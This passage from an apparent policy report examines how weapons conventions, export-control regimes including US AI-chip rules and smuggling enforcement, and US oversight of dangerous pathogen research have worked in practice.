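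Iraq offers some evidence for each side. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far wider powers there than the protocol would have given them. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme until 1995, when the inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had imported laboratory supplies its hospitals could not have needed. So inspectors can uncover a large biological programme, though it took them four years in a defeated country. *Lessons from weapons inspections in Iraq and Syria*, written by the man who later led the UN's 2013 investigation in Syria, acknowledges that even then the inspectors could not guarantee that Iraq had no such weapons left.

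The convention still relies on a voluntary substitute for inspections. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence research. These confidence-building measures are politically binding, but nobody checks them. The Soviet Union took part from 1987, while Biopreparat was at its height. Participation passed 100 states for the first time in 2023, with 106 declarations, and reached 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The 2024 figure is about 60 percent of the parties. By mid-September 2025, 108 states had submitted declarations for that year.

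The declarations also contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying, and many are not public. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues question whether the submissions are complete and accurate. Filling in the forms may still be useful domestically, since it forces ministries to find out which laboratories their country has.

### How the chemical convention works

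The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires each new member to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the parts of its chemical industry that could be misused. The member must then destroy the weapons and eliminate the plants while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also make routine visits to declared industrial sites. The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if its owner means to use it as one, so a waterworks can legally keep chlorine even though using it in a bomb is banned.

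A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can negotiate over what inspectors see inside. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them, or 31, vote to do so.

If the Council finds a breach, it can tell the state to correct it by a deadline. The full membership can suspend some of the state's rights or recommend joint measures against it, such as sanctions. Grave cases can go to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council. Only the Security Council can authorise force, and the veto applies there again.

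| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Parties | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Declarations | Politically binding | Legally binding |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Inspection on suspicion | Only through the Security Council | At any member's request |

Many members were slow to complete even the paperwork. Almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, and the United States was late with its industry declaration. In 2013, 97 members had still not adopted all the domestic measures the treaty required. Trapp attributes much of this to governments underestimating the work, and the OPCW responded with advice, model laws and training. Chayes and Chayes would expect this kind of shortfall and this kind of remedy.

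### The destruction of the declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, completing the destruction of all chemical weapons declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997 (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so together they held more than nine-tenths of the total.

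Russia and the United States both finished destroying their chemical weapons after the treaty's final deadline of April 2012, which could not be extended. Russia was five years late and the United States eleven. In 2011, when the delay had become obvious, the treaty's members told the countries concerned to keep destroying their weapons, publish a timetable, report regularly and accept visits by Council members, rather than use the treaty's sanctions procedure. Trapp considers this a model of how to handle a breach. The outcome supports that view, but Russia and the United States were not trying to keep the weapons.

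The United States and the Soviet Union had both decided to destroy most of their chemical weapons before the treaty existed. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to cut each side's stockpile to 5,000 tonnes. Much of the 72,304 tonnes would therefore probably have been destroyed anyway. The inspectors probably mattered most for the last few thousand tonnes on each side, which neither government would readily have given up without proof that the other was doing the same.

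### Syria

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western governments threatened air strikes, and Russia and the United States made a last-minute deal under which Syria would join the convention and disarm. A joint OPCW-UN mission eliminated the declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes in roughly a year. The OPCW (2025) has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

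By 2014 there were new reports that toxic chemicals were being used in the Syrian war. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, cites a count of at least 336 chemical attacks during the conflict, about 98 percent of them by the government. Most involved chlorine, which Syria could lawfully own for civilian use.

Establishing who was behind the chemical attacks in Syria took years. The OPCW's first fact-finding team could determine whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. A joint UN–OPCW team then blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In 2020 its new team reported reasonable grounds to hold Syrian forces responsible for attacks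 in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

The threat of force in 2013 brought Syria into the treaty and led to the destruction of most of its known arsenal. Later measures achieved much less. American missiles struck a Syrian airbase in 2017, but aircraft were flying from it again within hours. Syria lost its vote in the OPCW in 2021, which could hardly matter to a government fighting for survival. Inspection had made it much easier to identify who had used chemical weapons, but Russia's protection limited the consequences for Syria.

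The inspections also had gaps. In January 2017 the OPCW told Syria that it would visit a research centre at Barzah, outside Damascus. Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, and the team arrived more than five weeks after the first notice and did not see every area. A second inspection that November found no sign of a breach, but the United States, Britain and France bombed the centre in April 2018, saying it was a chemical weapons site. The public evidence does not show whether their intelligence was wrong or the inspectors had missed something.

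President Assad's fall in December 2024 gave inspectors an unusual chance to check Syria's 2013 declaration with a new government's help. That declaration listed 26 sites. In January 2026, Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reported that the OPCW suspected more than 100 others. In May, inspectors announced that they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) covered the decision in July to restore Syria's voting rights. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

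### Russia and the inspection nobody has requested

Inspectors verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The Skripals survived, but a local woman who came across the discarded poison died. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. In July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the 2024 death of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops.

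Britain treated the Salisbury poisoning as a criminal case and asked the OPCW to confirm which poison the attackers had used. It hinted that Russia had not declared all of its chemical weapons programme, but never pursued this through the treaty's procedures for non-compliance. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection of Russia, Syria or any other country. The United States accused Iran for years of breaking the convention but never requested an inspection.

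Trapp suggests that governments feared the political risk and worried that a botched inspection would discredit the procedure. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser has in effect cleared the accused. In a country the size of Russia, the accuser would also need to know which building to name, and a few grams of poison are easy to move. Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested an inspection in Syria before it fired missiles, since it evidently had particular buildings in mind. That seems right, but judging by the Barzah visits, Syria would probably have found ways to delay.

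### Did the inspectors make the difference?

Inspection alone can't explain why the two conventions had such different results, because the selection effect applies here too. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme under the treaty without inspectors, while Russia and the United States destroyed about 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the treaty with them. But the Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons in 1972, and by 1993 neither Moscow nor Washington much wanted chemical ones. Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War and accepted them only under Gorbachev, when the same change in policy also reduced its temptation to cheat.

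Military value also explains part of the record. Chemical weapons do little against troops with masks and protective suits, and a nuclear power has other ways to deter an attack. Chemical weapons were more useful to Assad, whose forces used them on unprotected civilians. Most countries seem never to have wanted biological weapons, which are slow and hard to control. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says the biological convention played a major part in preventing their spread. That may be right, but few of the convention's 189 parties had a programme to give up.

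Biological programmes are also easier to hide than chemical ones. A chemical arsenal fit for a large war weighs thousands of tonnes, which inspectors can count and watch being destroyed, whereas a biological programme can keep a small stock and grow more when needed. Trapp points out that even for chemical weapons, strict accounting works only for declared weapons and the equipment used to make them, while checks on industry are closer to spot checks. A biological inspectorate would have to rely almost entirely on spot checks, so it would probably achieve less than the OPCW has.

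Syria allows a better comparison, because the government, the war and the treaty were the same throughout. Inspection seems to have had a real effect on the weapons Syria declared but little on those it hid. The declared weapons were destroyed, while some of the hidden ones outlasted the government. Syrian forces kept using chlorine and some sarin, but no later attack killed as many people as the one on Ghouta. The loss of 1,300 tonnes of declared weapons is a plausible reason, though fear of another American threat may have contributed.

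### The biological talks in 2026

Verification returned to the biological convention's agenda in 2022, when the parties set up a working group to consider stronger measures, including legally binding ones. The group decides by consensus, so any of the 189 parties can block the result. Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections. In August 2026 the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Developing countries want a way to challenge refusals to export biological equipment to them, but the exporting countries want to keep control of those decisions.

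Delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because the chair had set aside the hardest disputes and no state has to honour its agreement to any paragraph unless every state accepts the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

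The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before it reports to a conference of the parties in 2027. The draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to organise technical cooperation. It would also set up a further working group to discuss possible verification arrangements.

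## Export controls: shared guidelines, national licences and AI chips

The export refusals that developing countries complain about in the biological weapons talks come from a system that combines promises between governments with national law. Governments agree which goods to keep away from suspected weapons programmes. This agreement is politically but not legally binding, so a government that grants a licence it had promised to refuse breaks no law. Each government writes the agreed list into its own licensing law, which binds its companies, and a company that ships a centrifuge part without a licence can face prosecution.

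### Four supplier groups

Four groups of exporting countries draw up the shared lists.

| Group | Founded | Member states | Goods covered | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Reactors, nuclear fuel and related equipment | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 | Chemicals, microbes and equipment usable for chemical or biological weapons | Outside | Outside |
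| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Member | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and advanced civilian technology with military uses | Member | Outside |

Members have often added to the lists after discovering what they had failed to stop. Supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In 1992 they added dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, after learning how much Iraq's secret bomb programme had relied on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes how the Australia Group started with chemical weapons and later added biological ones.

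Suppose a German company wants to sell a specialised vacuum pump to a buyer abroad. The pump is on the nuclear group's list, so the company must apply to the German licensing office. If the office suspects a weapons programme and refuses, Germany tells the other members, so that the buyer cannot simply go to a supplier in Italy or Japan. Since 2004 the guidelines have also let members block unlisted goods they suspect are meant for a nuclear weapons programme. This arrangement suits governments that would rather not arm anyone but do not want their companies to lose the sale to a competitor. Like the rivals who hold back only if the other does, these governments mainly need reassurance that the others will refuse too.

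All four groups work by consensus, but they agree only on lists and guidelines, not on individual sales. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that members must keep national controls as rigorous as those of the countries in CoCom, the Cold War committee that Wassenaar replaced. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies, 17 countries by the end, used CoCom to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc and China. A member needed the committee's approval to export a listed item, and any other member could veto the sale. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so the veto was only politically binding, but it gave the committee a formal decision structure that today's groups lack.

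The veto could not block a sale if the exporter lied about what it was selling. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The company had told the Japanese government that the machines were a simpler model, so the committee never considered the sale. Two managers received suspended sentences in Japan, and the US Congress barred the company's products from the American market for three years.

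### Nuclear sales to India and Pakistan

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their nuclear activities. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt. India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and had a weapons programme, did not qualify.

Russia nevertheless shipped low-enriched uranium to India's Tarapur power station in early 2001. The Arms Control Association reports that 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members had declared beforehand that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. The State Department publicly called the shipment a violation, in a statement listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Suppliers Group [NSG] News*. The group had no penalty to impose, and Russia remained a member.

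Russia justified the sale on safety grounds, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The guidelines make an exception for supplies needed to run an inspected plant safely. When Russia planned another shipment in 2006, Indian officials cited the same exception and added that Tarapur would otherwise have to shut down, according to Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006). The shutdown argument sounds more like a worry about electricity than about safety. But the guidelines had some effect, since Russia had reportedly turned down an Indian request in 2004 because of them.

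National law made little difference here, because the Russian government administered it and wanted the sale. *Limiting guidelines*, an article in the Indian magazine Frontline, points out that Russian export law already incorporated the group's guidelines.

In September 2008 the group exempted India from the safeguards condition after heavy American lobbying. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way. India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to open its civilian reactors, but not its military plants, to inspectors. The exemption brought Russia's sales to India within the group's rules.

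Pakistan has no such exemption. When China joined the group in 2004, the other members accepted its existing commitment to build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. China later supplied two more reactors there and said the earlier agreement covered them. It has since built two much larger reactors near Karachi and begun a fifth at Chashma. International inspectors visit these plants, but not Pakistan's weapons facilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes the Russian and Chinese exports as tests of the group's credibility.

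NTI says that members otherwise apply the safeguards condition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every other customer had already accepted full inspections by joining the NPT. The condition adds a requirement only for the few countries outside the treaty, chiefly India, Pakistan and Israel, and two of those three have bought reactors.

Although the guideline had no legal force, it still hurt India badly while it applied, mainly because most suppliers followed it. By 2008 Indian reactors were so short of uranium that they were running at about half capacity, and the government risked its majority in parliament to get the exemption.

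### Missiles and American sanctions

The missile regime's best-known success is the end of the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina developed in the 1980s with Egyptian and Iraqi backing and technology from European companies. Its designers wanted it to carry 500 kilograms about 1,000 kilometres. In 1987 the regime's seven founders, including West Germany, Italy and France, agreed on a strong presumption against exporting missiles that could carry that weight 300 kilometres or more. Egypt withdrew in 1989. President Carlos Menem froze the project in 1990 and cancelled it in 1991, and Argentina joined the regime in 1993.

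The guidelines made European technology harder to get, but Menem had other reasons to stop. He wanted better relations with Washington during an economic crisis, and he wanted control over the air force, which ran the project. A UN embargo also ruled out sales to Iraq, the most likely customer, after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

Since November 1990 American law has required the president to impose sanctions on foreign companies that spread missile technology covered by the regime. The usual penalty is a ban of at least two years on receiving American government contracts and licences for certain American exports. Menem froze the Condor before the law took effect, so it cannot explain his decision, although American pressure in general probably does.

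The statute's effect is clearer in another case. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian space company Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency over a contract for rocket engines and the technology to make them. Russia was not yet a member of the regime. The next year it agreed to sell the engines without the technology, and it gained access to the American market for satellite launches. India developed its own engine of this type, which first flew successfully in 2014. Together, the sanctions and the reward of market access seem to have long delayed India's acquisition of the technology.

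American sanctions worked less well against China. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan and lifted them after China promised to observe the guidelines. It imposed more in 1993 after further transfers. In 2000 it concluded that Chinese companies had helped Pakistan's missile programme, but waived the penalties in return for a new promise. Sanctions gave the guidelines force only when the United States was willing to use them, and only against companies and governments that needed the American market more than the sale.

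### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Guidelines among suppliers cannot stop a business that operates in countries outside the group. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s to help Pakistan make bomb material. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of engineers and traders in several countries. A Malaysian factory made thousands of parts for Libya. Malaysia did not belong to the nuclear group, and its police concluded that the factory had broken no Malaysian law.

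In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying some of these parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which legally binds every UN member. States must outlaw attempts by private actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also control the export, transit and financing of related materials, and penalise violators. A Council committee collects reports from states and arranges help for them.

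The resolution covered countries that would never have joined a supplier group. It requires states to have "appropriate effective" laws but doesn't list the goods that states must control, so many countries have borrowed the supplier groups' lists. It also sets no penalty for states that are slow to pass these laws. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law only in 2010. In July 2025 it used that law to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

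### Deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

A consensus rule is a serious handicap when a likely target of the controls is also a member. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several additions to the Wassenaar lists. Even when relations were better, adding a technology could take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

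Other members have bypassed the veto by adopting their own national controls. France did so for quantum technology in February 2024, and Britain, Japan and Norway were among those that took similar steps. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a later chapter covering 2025, reports that more states and the European Union have since adopted controls on items that Russia had blocked. Companies in those countries now face binding rules that the group could not recommend. Companies elsewhere may be free to sell the same goods, and exporters have to keep track of several lists.

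The deadlock is only partial. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists that year, and SIPRI found incremental updates across the four groups.

### American controls on AI chips

The United States restricted exports of AI chips without waiting for a supplier group to agree. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, required a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, and in most cases its policy was to refuse. The rule applies to chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, even though a Taiwanese company makes them, because they depend on American technology.

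The rule set precise limits on computing performance and on how quickly chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that exchanged data just slowly enough to be legal. The bureau restricted those chips a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them too, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI. Nvidia obeyed the law throughout, and China continued to receive a large amount of computing power.

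| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that cover Nvidia's redesigned chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Reversal of the H20 restriction |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some advanced chips |
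| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for data centres serving Chinese companies; repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 change ended the presumption of denial for exporters that meet security, testing and production conditions, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. It covers Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, a chip that the 2022 rule had kept out of China. By July, H200s had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1, an outlet that covers Congress. A shipment that would have been a crime in 2025 could therefore be legal a year later with a licence.

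The bureau then tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had generally been free to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with computing equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Exporters also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements as open to challenge.

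### How many chips reached China illegally

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 160,000 of these arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when the chips were more powerful and the H20 restriction had increased demand.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legal supply chains, a total of nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the amount each one sells. The medians are about 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

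This agreement is encouraging, but both figures rest on thin evidence. Almost nine-tenths of the alleged missing chips come from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI also has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its central estimate is 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from that work, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

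Without the controls, Chinese companies would very probably have bought far more AI chips, so even large-scale smuggling doesn't show that the controls failed. Epoch AI's figures imply that China held about 8 or 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data centre revenue. The comparison is rough, because American companies have since increased their spending enormously and China has discouraged some purchases. It also leaves out chips rented abroad.

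### Prosecutions and enforcement staff

The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro servers. In March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company. Prosecutors accused him and two others of conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to China (Fortune, 2026). They did not charge Supermicro itself. In October one of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The article puts the value of the scheme at about $2.5 billion, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China.

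Smaller smuggling cases also involve large sums. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes three arrests in March over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on 1 October over servers worth more than $300 million.

Companies that sell chipmaking technology have also agreed to large penalties. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of chip production equipment to China, and the software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million, according to Fortune. The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), testimony to Congress by the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler. He said many businesses had previously treated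 export penalties as a cost of doing business.

Some brokers might still smuggle servers despite the fines. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Epoch AI says that smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A broker who bought servers for $10 million would therefore gain $5 million to $10 million before expenses, and the maximum fine would be $20 million. With a 25 percent chance of paying that fine, the expected fine is $5 million, which equals the lowest of those gains. The true chance is probably lower, since smugglers who are exposed are not always fined. Peters's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), testimony by the official in charge of enforcement, likewise argues that the financial penalties are too low to deter violators.

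The threat of prison deters people American police can arrest much more than it deters a dealer in China, where selling these chips is legal.

The enforcement unit is small for the job. In July 2026 it had 299 positions, including 25 officials stationed abroad, and an annual budget of $122 million. The alleged Supermicro scheme alone was worth about 20 times that budget. A year earlier the bureau had only 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios (2025). The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported that the White House withheld $20 million in March 2025, about a tenth of the bureau's whole budget. The administration has since changed course and asked for 669 enforcement positions, 65 officials abroad and $301 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Officials who want more money have reason to stress how overworked their staff are, but these figures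 support their claim.

### Nvidia's testimony

Nvidia long said it had no evidence that its advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing them, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

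Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which build them into servers and resell them. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia could not control every later sale, so its knowledge of its customers is crucial. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a government investigation into Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Nvidia later got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some equipment, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having misled investors and the public. Huang denied lying and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

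A rule that depends on what a seller knew gives the seller little reason to look closely. Nvidia has introduced software to help locate its chips, which could make it harder for the company to claim ignorance. Senators asked why Nvidia had not found out more earlier.

### Where licensing law had more effect

The guidelines gave the 32 governments that objected to the Tarapur shipment no means of stopping it. The chip rules let American officials refuse a sale, arrest an executive and take a company's profits. These powers make a large practical difference, but they apply only to companies and their staff. Washington could still relax the rules when its priorities changed, as it did with the H20 and H200 chips. Russia similarly kept control of its own export law.

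Licensing law also seems to work better on the machines that make chips than on the chips themselves. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Each is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing. The Dutch government licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018 but, after American pressure, did not renew the licence when it expired the next year. ASML never shipped the machine. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the difficulties of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to American and allied controls on such equipment. It calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, they would provide only about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

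That calculation comes from an argument for keeping the controls. China is spending heavily to build its own machines, and the Applied Materials case shows that less advanced equipment can get past the controls. But a few suppliers selling a small number of large machines are much easier to supervise than millions of chips that pass through many hands. The governments of the main supplier countries, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, were also willing to refuse the sales.

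## Dangerous pathogen research: from advice to funding bans

Unlike export licensing, most American rules on dangerous pathogen research are funding conditions, so they apply only to scientists and institutions that take federal money. Oversight began in the 1970s as advice that scientists gave one another. Funding conditions followed, and then criminal penalties for possessing certain microbes without a license. Since July 2026 the government has also refused to fund a class of experiments it considers too dangerous.

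### The moratorium of 1974

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Nobody could enforce the request, yet no violation has come to light. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments.

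The pause held partly because it lasted only seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. Few laboratories could do the work, and several of the people who ran them had signed the letter. Scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to get credit, and there was no biotechnology industry yet to offer other rewards. No laboratory fell behind by waiting as long as its rivals waited too. Many scientists also expected Congress to step in if they did nothing.

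### Guidelines that bind grant holders

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar conclusions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. NIH (2026) makes compliance a condition of funding, so despite their name the guidelines are binding on the institutions it funds. Each institution must set up a biosafety committee, follow the containment rules and report serious accidents.

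Companies without NIH grants could only promise to follow the guidelines. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory within its limits. Biotechnology companies still settled there despite the binding rule.

A race to clone the rat insulin gene soon tested the funding condition. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco used genetic material that NIH had not yet certified as safe for the purpose. The scientists later said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The public learned of the breach that autumn from a news report in Science. Competition was much stronger than in 1974, and NIH depended on laboratories to report their own breaches.

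The guidelines are still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers biohazards generally, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. The new policy would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals through the air. Supporters hoped the studies would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared an accident or that somebody would copy the methods. Experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties are called gain-of-function research. The term also covers much routine laboratory work, which has made the argument over it harder to settle.

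In December 2011 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the methods. The board had no power to stop publication. The journals waited while officials looked for a way to share the details only with researchers who needed them, but no such system was ready. In March 2012 the board read revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by June. The board's advice had delayed them for several months.

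The Dutch government had a stronger tool in export control law. It treated Fouchier's manuscript as controlled technology and told him that he needed an export licence to send it to Science. He first said he would send it without one, which could have led to a prison sentence, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence, so the requirement did not change the outcome, but it did make him ask for permission.

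Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped the experiments voluntarily. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 others announced a 60-day pause, which they later extended. It lasted until January 2013, a month before the American government released new rules for such research, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. As in 1974, the people who promised to stop were largely the people able to do the work. They also gave up less than it seemed, since their main funder was still deciding which research to fund.

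### The funding pause and the reviews that followed

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories disclosed a series of lapses, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The halt affected 21 projects. NIH later let 10 of them resume, including five on MERS.

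The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". Klotz and Koblentz considered its principles reasonable but thought the department could strengthen the review process. NIH staff first decided whether a proposal could be "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. If so, they sent it to a department committee for advice, and the funder then made the decision.

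By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects in five years. The framework covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and it exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development. It also let the agency that wanted to fund the research decide whether to refer it for review. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had set no standard for "reasonably anticipated", so risky proposals could miss review. It also recommended that the department tell the public more about how the reviews worked. The small number of reviews could mean that scientists had stopped proposing such experiments or that NIH was not referring them. Outsiders could not tell which, because they could not see the proposals that NIH had not referred.

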